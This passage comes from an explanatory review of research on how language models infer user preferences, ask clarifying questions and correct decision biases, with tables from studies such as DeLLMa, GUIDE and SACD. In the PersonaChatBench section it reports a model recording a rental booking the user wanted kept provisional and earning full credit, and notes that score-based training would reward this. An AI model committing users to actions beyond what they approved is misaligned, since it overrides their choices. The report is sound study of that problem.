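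The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its four features are distance, price, rating and amenities. Web shopping is a harder test of transfer, because it uses descriptions of real products and users who want something specific, such as a machine-washable shirt. On this task, training on Bayesian guesses beat training on correct answers by only 3 to 12 points. For Qwen, either kind of training produced most of the gain, so practice in adapting to a user probably mattered more than the Bayesian guesses. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%.

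*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the method to assistants that choose their own questions. In its film task, the model also learns to write out its estimate of the user's preferences and a score for every candidate film. It then recommends the highest-scoring film.

### Do the trained models reason like Bayesians?

A model could copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing anything like its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined whether this was true of the trained versions of Gemma. They trained probes, simple formulas meant to estimate the model's beliefs from its internal activity. For each feature, a probe gives a probability for each of the five possible weights.

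| Test | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the Bayesian assistant's recommendation | 84% | 69% |
| Distance between decoded beliefs and the assistant's (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Responds correctly to an implanted belief | 77% | 52% |
| Makes the assistant's recommendation if a formula applies the decoded beliefs | 86% | 78% |

The beliefs became readable in the middle layers of the network. They were closer to the Bayesian assistant's beliefs than those of a probe that treated all five weights as equally likely, whose distance was 0.62 to 0.77 depending on the feature. They also stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the earlier rounds, as Bayes' rule requires. When some of the user's choices were random, the decoded beliefs were too certain, but this may be because the probes were trained only on consistent users.

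To test whether the model used these beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues implanted new ones, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changed its answer would score 50%, so the model trained on correct answers, which scored 52%, barely responded to the implanted beliefs. This comparison somewhat favours the model trained on Bayesian guesses, because the researchers chose where to implant the beliefs based on what worked for that model.

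The title's claim rests on the last row of the table. A formula that made the best possible recommendations from the decoded beliefs agreed with the Bayesian assistant 86% of the time, and the model's own recommendations agreed 84% of the time. The model therefore chose almost as well as its beliefs allowed, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccurate beliefs. The model trained on correct answers lost 9 points because it did not fully use the information it represented. But the probes recover only part of the information in a model. If the model's real beliefs are better than the decoded ones, it uses them less fully than these figures suggest.

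The model also does not seem to update round by round. When the researchers restricted it to passing information from one round to the next, its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When it could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. Both methods give the same posterior in theory, but the model seems to depend more on gathering the evidence at once.

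### Users who choose inconsistently

Qiu and colleagues also asked 500 people to rate their own preferences and then choose flights. The untrained models did surprisingly well with these users from the start, but did not improve over the rounds. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. This rule works for most travellers, who do prefer cheap flights, but fails those with unusual preferences. Untrained Gemma was indeed less accurate the further users' preferences were from the model's default assumptions.

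With real users, the Bayesian assistant did worse than the LLMs trained to imitate it. It assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single careless choice permanently rules out a person's true preferences. In simulations, the trained Gemma was also more accurate than the Bayesian assistant when users chose against their preferences 10% to 60% of the time. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for mistakes, as in the 80% and 10% example, would avoid this problem.

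LLMs can make a similar assumption. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models from 2024 to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that strategy. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions came closer to people's actual choices.

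Part of the gap is reasonable, because if 60% of people choose the better gamble, that gamble is the best guess for any one person. But the models made similar errors when Liu and colleagues asked them what share of people would choose each gamble.

The team also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Someone who takes one sweet instead of two others probably likes that sweet a lot. GPT-4o ranked 47 such choices by how strong a preference each revealed, and its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. People also tend to treat each other's choices as rational, so a model that makes the same mistake can seem perceptive. If a hurried user books the first flight on the list, a model may infer, as a friend might, that the user likes that airline.

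Newer evidence is mixed. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had LLMs play the participants in business experiments and found that, on average, the LLMs' decisions were closer to the best ones than people's were. One experiment measured how strongly forecasters react to the latest change. The ideal reaction was 0 in a stable market and 0.94 in an unstable one, while people's reactions were 0.59 and 0.89. Every model reacted less than people in both markets, so they were closer to the ideal in the stable market but further from it in the unstable one.

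### Do models ask?

By asking the user, a model can learn in one turn what it would need several of the user's choices to infer. But according to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), LLMs rarely ask for clarification on their own, even though they can recognise that a question is ambiguous when asked to check. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the user's question was ambiguous.

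*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on 806 tasks in health, coding, mathematics, finance, customer service and travel. An LLM played users with different needs, which the tested model could learn only from the conversation. One score measured how well the model met needs the user had expressed. For health tasks, another measured how much of the relevant history the model covered.

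| Model | Met expressed needs (health) | Covered the relevant history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 98.5 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.6 | 59.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4 | 61.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.1 | 62.3 |

GPT-6 Sol responded almost perfectly to what patients said they wanted but covered much less of the history than the other four. In one case, it met every need expressed by a reserved patient and a forthcoming one, but covered 27% of the history with the reserved patient and 69% with the forthcoming one. All 20 models covered more with well-informed, open patients than with private, hurried ones. The main grader, GPT-6 Luna, may score models from its own family too highly, but that could not explain GPT-6 Sol's low score.

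Those questions concern medical facts more than goals. The travel tasks come closer to testing goals, and they show how a scoring rule can discourage asking. GPT-6 Luna postponed a booking as the user wished and received no credit, because the original scoring rule requires a recorded choice. Gemini 3.7 received full credit after recording a rental car that the user had wanted to keep provisional. Kimi K3 asked for confirmation first and did well on both measures. Training a model on the task score alone would reward it for booking before the user wanted to.

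Asking more questions does not guarantee that a model learns what the user wants. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Mistral-Small-24B asked about six questions per task, Qwen3.5-27B four and Gemma-4-26B two. Most of these questions were about whether a plan fitted the user's goals, and fewer than a fifth of Qwen's asked what the goals were. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests models on requests that lack crucial information, deducts four of ten points if a model's questions miss the most important gap.

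Sometimes the user does not yet have a preference to report. A person buying a first camera may have no view on sensor size until someone explains what it does. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants with simulated users of this kind. No model explained technical features unprompted, and none recovered more than 54% of the user's preferences, even though the models used all the available turns. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions were requests to confirm something the user had already clearly stated.

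### When a question is worth asking

Questions also cost the user time and patience. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose that an agent should ask only if

expected utility after the answer − expected utility of acting now > cost of asking.

Suppose the right flight is worth $100 to a user and the wrong one $40, and the agent thinks the user is equally likely to be thrifty or hurried. Booking now is worth $70 on average. Asking whether price or time matters more would raise this to $100, so the question is worth $30. If answering takes $2 worth of the user's effort, the agent should ask. If the agent is instead 97% sure which flight is right, booking now is worth $98.20, so the question is worth only $1.80 and the agent should book. A question whose answer would not change the booking is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is of the answer.

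In Dong and colleagues' method, an LLM estimates how likely each goal is, simulates the possible answers to each question and calculates the question's value. They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, shopping and a version of the flight task in which the agent can ask about preferences. The table shows Gemini's scores on a mixture of guessing animals and diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal.

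| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative | What the alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asked five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The comparison favors the alternatives, because the researchers picked the best one for each cost after seeing the results, while their own rule needed no adjustment. A fixed policy can do very badly when the cost changes. Always asking five questions was the best alternative at a cost of 0.05 but scored −4.60 at a cost of 0.20. Telling the model to ask when necessary gave inconsistent results.

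When the penalty for asking was highest, the value-of-information rule did worse than never asking, so it still led the model to ask too many questions. This may be because the rule relies on the model's own probabilities, which were poorly calibrated for diagnoses. If the model overestimates how much an answer will help, it will ask questions whose benefit is smaller than the penalty.

The researchers also chose the penalty for asking a question and made it the same for every question, whereas a real user probably minds the tenth question more than the first. The agents chose from prepared questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

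## Methods for correcting the biases

The value-of-information rule takes its estimates from an LLM and leaves the arithmetic to a program. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, applied the same idea to a whole decision. DeLLMa, short for decision-making large language model assistant, starts from a user's goal, a list of options and some background documents. It has four steps:

1. List the unknowns. The LLM names factors that could affect the goal, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each. A state is one value for every factor, so five factors with three values each give 3⁵, or 243, states.
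2. Estimate their probabilities. The LLM rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings into probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. Elicit utilities by comparison. The program draws states at random according to these probabilities and pairs them with the options. The LLM ranks batches of these outcomes by how well they serve the user's goal, and a statistical model turns the rankings into utilities.
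4. Compute expected utility. The program averages each option's utilities over the sampled states and recommends the option with the highest average.

The statistical model in the third step assumes that the LLM ranks outcome *i* above outcome *j* with probability

exp(*uᵢ*) / (exp(*uᵢ*) + exp(*uⱼ*)),

where *u* is an outcome's utility. It looks for the utilities that best explain the rankings.

### Two crops and two kinds of weather

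Suppose a grower has to choose between avocados and pears, and the only unknown is whether the year will be dry. The LLM puts the chance of a dry year at 30%, and the outcomes have these utilities:

| Option | Dry year (30%) | Wet year (70%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 20 | 90 | 69 |
| Pears | 60 | 65 | 63.5 |

Avocados are the better choice when the chance of a dry year is below 38%. If the true chance is 50%, avocados are worth 55 and pears 62.5, so a forecast 20 percentage points too low leads to the wrong crop.

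Errors in utilities can be harder to notice. Suppose the grower has a large loan and a failed avocado crop would mean bankruptcy, so its utility is −50 instead of 20. The expected utility of avocados falls to 48, and pears become the better choice. But the order of the four outcomes stays the same, with avocados in a dry year at the bottom. DeLLMa infers the gaps between outcomes from how consistently the LLM ranks one above another, and an LLM may rank a merely poor harvest last just as consistently as it would bankruptcy, so the method can underestimate how bad a disaster would be. Comparisons between gambles would reveal the difference, because a grower would give up much more to avoid a small risk of bankruptcy than to avoid the same risk of a poor harvest.

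### DeLLMa's results

Liu and colleagues tested DeLLMa mainly with GPT-4. In one task, the LLM read a US government report from September 2021 and chose the fruit that would earn the most in the following year. In the other, it read two years of share prices and chose the share that would gain the most in December 2023. DeLLMa's best set-up chose correctly in 73.3% of the fruit problems and 64.2% of the share problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 33.3% and 35.0% with a direct prompt, hardly better than the 30% expected from random guessing. The cost per decision was similar, at $0.09 to $0.37 for DeLLMa and $0.21 for o1-preview.

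GPT-4 did much worse when it only worked through similar steps in writing, by listing unknowns, estimating how likely they were and then choosing. When there were many options, this prompt and the other simple ones often did worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues observed that the answers tended to repeat the sentiment of the documents and leave out what would happen if conditions changed.

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because the 120 fruit problems are all the combinations of two or more fruits from the same seven. The most profitable fruit appears in 63 of them. A method that could identify only this fruit as the best would get 52.5% of the problems right, and one that could also identify the second-best would get 78% right. The share problems have the same structure and cover a single month, so a few lucky judgments could account for much of the gain.

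GPT-4's forecasts also contributed little. With fewer samples, it was right in 60.0% of the fruit problems using its own probabilities and in 58.3% when the researchers made all values equally likely, a difference of two problems out of 120. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the method tolerates poor forecasts. The small difference also suggests that most of the benefit came from comparing many imagined outcomes. Claude 3 depended more on its forecasts, and its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 32.5% with the same change.

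The researchers checked the utilities by comparing the rankings with their own preferences. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers on 70.4% of pairs, and they agreed with one another on 77.5%. But the goal in both tasks was to make money, so the tests provide little evidence about users with more personal goals.

### Finding the step that fails

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, developed a way to tell whether a bad choice comes from a model's probabilities or from how it uses them. They divide the expected loss from a choice, compared with the best possible choice, into two parts:

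total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual.

The belief loss is the extra loss from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the extra loss from the model's actual choice, compared with the choice its stated probability implies.

In the treatment example, the correct probability is 18%. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is 0.82 for treating and 0.55 for waiting. A model that states 40% and treats the patient has a belief loss of 0.27 and no residual. A model that states 18% but still treats has no belief loss and a residual of 0.27. If a model states 40% but waits, the residual is −0.27 and the two errors cancel out.

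In the researchers' test, models saw a table of past cases and had to judge a new one. When each case had at most one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors, nor did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with high reasoning. With three or five features, they began to lose points, mainly because their probability estimates were inaccurate. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made choices that lost points even in the simplest cases. When the prompt gave it the probability, its choices were consistent with that probability only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning, but were reliably consistent with medium reasoning.

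When costs are clearly stated, a strong reasoning model would probably benefit more from better estimates than from a program that does the final arithmetic. Part of the belief loss may come from the test itself, since the models had to guess how the features combined. The loss shrank when the researchers scored the same answers by a different plausible rule.

A procedure such as DeLLMa also needs a model's stated probabilities to reflect what the model knows. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) found that in medical diagnosis, stated probabilities often leave out information that affects the model's decisions, though the omissions are small in the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models chose which contracts to accept roughly rationally, given their own estimates of success.

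Sun and colleagues also trained models on each step. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the probabilities but not necessarily the choices. Rewarding good choices improved them but left the stated probabilities no better, so a user would be unable to check the reasoning. Rewarding both improved both, but the gains depended on using the same question format in training and testing.

### Asking the user for the utilities

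Unlike DeLLMa, the system in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) asks the user to compare outcomes. It keeps 200 possible sets of the user's priorities, each with a probability, and selects the question that should most reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the options. The user may have to choose between two options, say which of two priorities matters more, or confirm a rule. The user can also write free text, which an LLM (Claude Opus 4.7) converts into evidence about the priorities. A program then recommends the option with the highest expected utility.

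For choices between two options, GUIDE uses the same kind of formula as DeLLMa, with the utilities divided by 0.5. Suppose an investor is equally likely to be cautious or bold. A cautious investor would value fund A at 0.7 and fund B at 0.3, and a bold one the reverse. A cautious investor would then have a 69% chance of choosing A, and a bold one 31%, so choosing A raises the probability that the investor is cautious from 50% to 69%. One careless answer therefore can't rule out the user's true priorities, whereas it could with the Bayesian assistant that recommended flights. Users can also set absolute rules, so the grower could exclude any plan that risks bankruptcy.

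In tests with simulated investors, GUIDE made better recommendations after the first few questions than an LLM alone or two earlier systems did. Mixing several types of question made its later recommendations less stable. The system's initial assumptions come from a survey of investors, so a developer would need similar data for each new field. Tiwari and colleagues have not yet reported results with real users.

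Neither system fully solves the problem for an agent that acts over many steps. *PlanU* (2025), a paper on planning under uncertainty, notes that DeLLMa does not use feedback from its environment.

### Rewriting a biased prompt

*Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents self-adaptive cognitive debiasing (SACD), a method that tries to remove the source of a bias from the prompt before the model makes its decision. An LLM splits the prompt into sentences and judges whether each could bias the answer. If any could, it identifies the type of bias and rewrites the prompt. It repeats these steps until it finds nothing more to correct, and then answers the rewritten prompt.

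The researchers added misleading sentences to questions with two possible answers, A and B, of which A was always correct. The sentences claimed that 70% of the correct answers were B (availability bias), that most people chose B (bandwagon bias), or that wrongly choosing A would bring severe punishment but wrongly choosing B would bring none (loss aversion). The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy with one such sentence, averaged over the three types, and with several at once.

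| Task | Misleading sentences | Prompt unchanged | Warning about bias | One rewrite | SACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | One | 76% | 79% | 94% | 95% |
| | Several | 19% | 50% | 88% | 96% |
| Biomedicine | One | 43% | 58% | 90% | 90% |
| | Several | 0% | 0% | 77% | 88% |
| Law | One | 64% | 75% | 93% | 94% |
| | Several | 9% | 33% | 85% | 94% |

When a prompt contained one misleading sentence, a single request to rewrite the prompt worked about as well as the loop. The loop did better with several misleading sentences, though each of those figures comes from only 100 questions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first round raised average accuracy by 26 to 44 percentage points, depending on the task, and later rounds added 3 to 9 points. Every round requires additional calls to the LLM.

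These results overstate how useful the method would be in practice, because the added sentences always pointed to the wrong answer. If 70% of similar questions really do have the answer B, a sound decision should use that as a prior. The sentence about punishment is a bigger problem for the method because it states the penalty for each error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong A loses 10 and a wrong B loses nothing. Choosing A is then worthwhile only if its probability is above 92%. GPT-4o's 4% accuracy on the biomedical questions with this sentence may therefore partly reflect a reasonable response to the penalty, and a method that deletes the sentence would remove information about what the user cares about. Lyu and colleagues did not test prompts in which such sentences were true and useful.

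### Warnings and examples

A general warning reduces bias much less than a rewrite does. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) asked an OpenAI model to keep cognitive biases and other pitfalls in mind in ten medical cases. Its answers became 50% longer and discussed biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. An answer that discusses possible biases may therefore be no less biased.

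*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions with added sentences meant to cause one of seven biases. The sentences lowered accuracy by 10% to 26%, and three corrective prompts recovered only part of the loss.

Showing a model examples of biased answers can work better than warning it about bias. In *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, a warning multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 0.6 for Llama-3.3-70B, while examples multiplied them by 0.1. If the model had given biased answers 40% of the time, a warning would have reduced this to 29% and examples to 6%. But in the tests by Lyu and colleagues, examples lowered GPT-4o's average accuracy on the finance task from 61.5% to 24.5%. They suspect that the examples changed the prompt too much. Examples are therefore worth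 testing on cases with known answers before they are used.

### Steering away from a bias

*CogBias* compares corrective prompts with changes to a model's internal activity across four groups of biases. Judgment biases include anchoring, and information-processing biases include choosing a product because of its place in a comparison. Social biases involve stereotypes, and response biases involve favouring the first option in a survey question. The results for corrective prompts come from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

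| Type of bias | Effect of a corrective prompt | Reduction in bias from steering | Effect of steering on Qwen's other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Accuracy 4.4% lower | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing | Accuracy 1.1% lower | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
| Social | Accuracy 5.9% higher | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response | Position independence 40.5% higher | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

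Position independence is 1 − 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is how often the model picks the first option. The large gain in this score shows that prompts can greatly reduce position bias, but the exact size of the gain is hard to interpret because a model gets a perfect score by picking the first option half the time, while random choices on these questions would pick it only 37% of the time.

For judgment biases, accuracy means giving the same answer with and without a misleading cue. Any added instruction can change an answer, so the small decline in accuracy may not mean that the prompt made the cue more influential.

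To steer a model, the researchers recorded its internal activity on prompts that encouraged it to rely on a rule of thumb and on matching prompts that discouraged this. They multiplied the average difference between the two sets of recordings by a strength *α* and subtracted the result from the model's internal state as it answered. Chen and colleagues had similarly made Gemma-2-9B more cautious by adding a direction.

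Llama lost less than 1 percentage point on average on 25 tests of other abilities. Qwen lost much more when steered against judgment and information-processing biases. The researchers chose a strength *α* of 3.0 for that group of biases, and 0.3 or 0.4 for the other two groups.

There is little evidence that steering removed a specific bias. Directions chosen at random also reduced the bias scores, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned for one group of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model's usual answers. The researchers tried 93 combinations of strength and layer for each model and group, using only 100 samples per group. Picking the best of so many settings tends to exaggerate the gain.

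### Longer reasoning and inflexible answers

Longer reasoning needs no special procedure and helped in several of the tests described earlier. It almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's difficulty with contrary facts about default rules, and o1-mini lost only 2 percentage points when a patient supplied a mistaken explanation.

*Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* is less encouraging. Its researchers gave reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google ten medical scenarios in differently biased versions. One model mitigated six of the ten biases. Four persisted across the models:

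- the post hoc fallacy, or assuming that an earlier event caused a later one
- decoy effects, where an inferior extra option changes the choice between the others
- Occam's razor, or preferring a single explanation when there may be several
- hindsight bias, or judging a past decision by how it turned out

The model that mitigated six biases also gave inflexible recommendations. The researchers measured flexibility with Shannon entropy,

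−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is how often the model gives each answer. A model that recommends each of two treatments in half its runs has an entropy of 1 bit. With a 90–10 split the entropy is 0.47, and if the model always gives the same answer it is 0. Such a model would also have a bias score of 0, because its recommendation cannot differ between versions of a scenario. A low bias score can therefore come from inflexibility instead of a better weighing of the evidence.

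Giving the same answer every time is correct when the facts support only one answer. When reasonable patients would choose differently, it may mean that the model weighs the possible outcomes the same way for every patient. The models' answers also differed significantly from those of 2,507 physicians in every scenario, but this is weak evidence of error, since physicians have biases too.

The BiasMedQA study that compared warnings with examples also tested reasoning. Reasoning raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.0 for Llama-3.3-70B and 3.6 for Qwen3-32B, but did not consistently protect either model from bias. It made Llama more vulnerable to frequency bias (odds ratio 0.6) and recency bias (0.5). If these ratios multiply in the usual way, reasoning still doubled Llama's odds of a correct answer on the recency questions (4.0 × 0.5 = 2). A user would be better off with the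 reasoning version, even though the misleading sentence had a larger relative effect on it.

Reasoning probably helps most when the prompt contains a fact that settles the question or numbers that allow a calculation. It helps less when the misleading cue looks like ordinary evidence, as a remark about a doctor's recent patients might.

### The remedies compared

The table includes remedies from earlier sections. The results come from different models and tasks, so a larger gain does not mean a better remedy.

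| Remedy | Step it repairs | Main result | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility check | Noticing | GLM-5.1 avoided 57% of impossible tasks, up from 26% | May cause objections to feasible tasks |
| SACD | Noticing | GPT-4o was right 88% to 96% of the time with several misleading sentences, up from 0% to 19% | May delete real evidence or the user's costs |
| ECR-Agent | Explaining | Qwen3-32B diagnosed both cases in 24% of pairs, up from 12% | Most of the gain came from better diagnosis in general |
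| Longer reasoning | Several | Qwen3-32B's bias gap on default rules fell from 0.67 to 0.01 | Some biases remain; answers can be inflexible |
| Think in opposites, or find two rules | Testing | Average success with reasoning rose from 42% to 56% | The two-rule version did harm without reasoning |
| DeLLMa | Estimating and choosing | GPT-4 chose the best fruit in 73% of problems | Many LLM calls; rankings can hide a disaster |
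| Software that applies a threshold | Choosing | GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 | Does not correct overconfidence |
| Training on a target utility | Serving the user's goals | Six small models matched 85% to 98% of the target's choices | Transfers poorly beyond money |
| Bayesian teaching | Serving the user's goals | Gemma 2 9B chose the right flight 76% of the time, up from 37% | Smaller gains on web shopping |
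| GUIDE | Serving the user's goals | Better early recommendations for simulated investors | Needs survey data for each field |
| Activation steering | Several | Bias scores fell by 26% to 32% | Needs access to the model; can damage other abilities |

### Advice for users

Most of these methods are for developers, but users can apply simple versions of several in an ordinary chat. Researchers have mostly tested the individual steps on models, and have not shown that people who follow all of them make better decisions. In a 2026 editorial summarised in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan argue that medical studies should measure whether clinicians make better decisions with a model than alone.

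Suppose a homeowner finds a damp patch and wants to know whether to open the wall and look for a leaking pipe. The homeowner should first ask the model what else could cause the patch, what signs to expect from each cause, and which known facts count against a leak. These questions are more specific than telling the model to avoid bias, and they resemble the procedures that helped with diagnosis and rule-finding. The homeowner should keep any real evidence in the prompt, such as a plumber's opinion, and say where it came from.

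The homeowner should then start a new conversation and ask for the probability of a leak, without mentioning the costs or a preferred answer. The tests of stated costs showed that mentioning costs can shift the estimate. Repeating the question a few times shows how stable the estimate is, although a stable estimate can still be wrong.

Costs are clearest when stated as numbers. If opening the wall for nothing would cost $500 and ignoring a leak would cause $4,000 of damage, a miss is eight times as bad as a false alarm, and opening the wall is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is above 500/4,500, or about 11%. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a test that states the same preference as a probability threshold, as the costs of the two errors, or as a bet. A user can try both the threshold and the costs. If the recommendation changes between them, the model is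 not following the costs reliably.

The last step is to check that the recommendation follows from the numbers. If the model puts the chance of a leak at 25%, advice to wait would contradict its estimate. At 8%, waiting would be right. If the estimates fall on both sides of the 11% threshold, a cheap moisture test may help more than another answer from the model.
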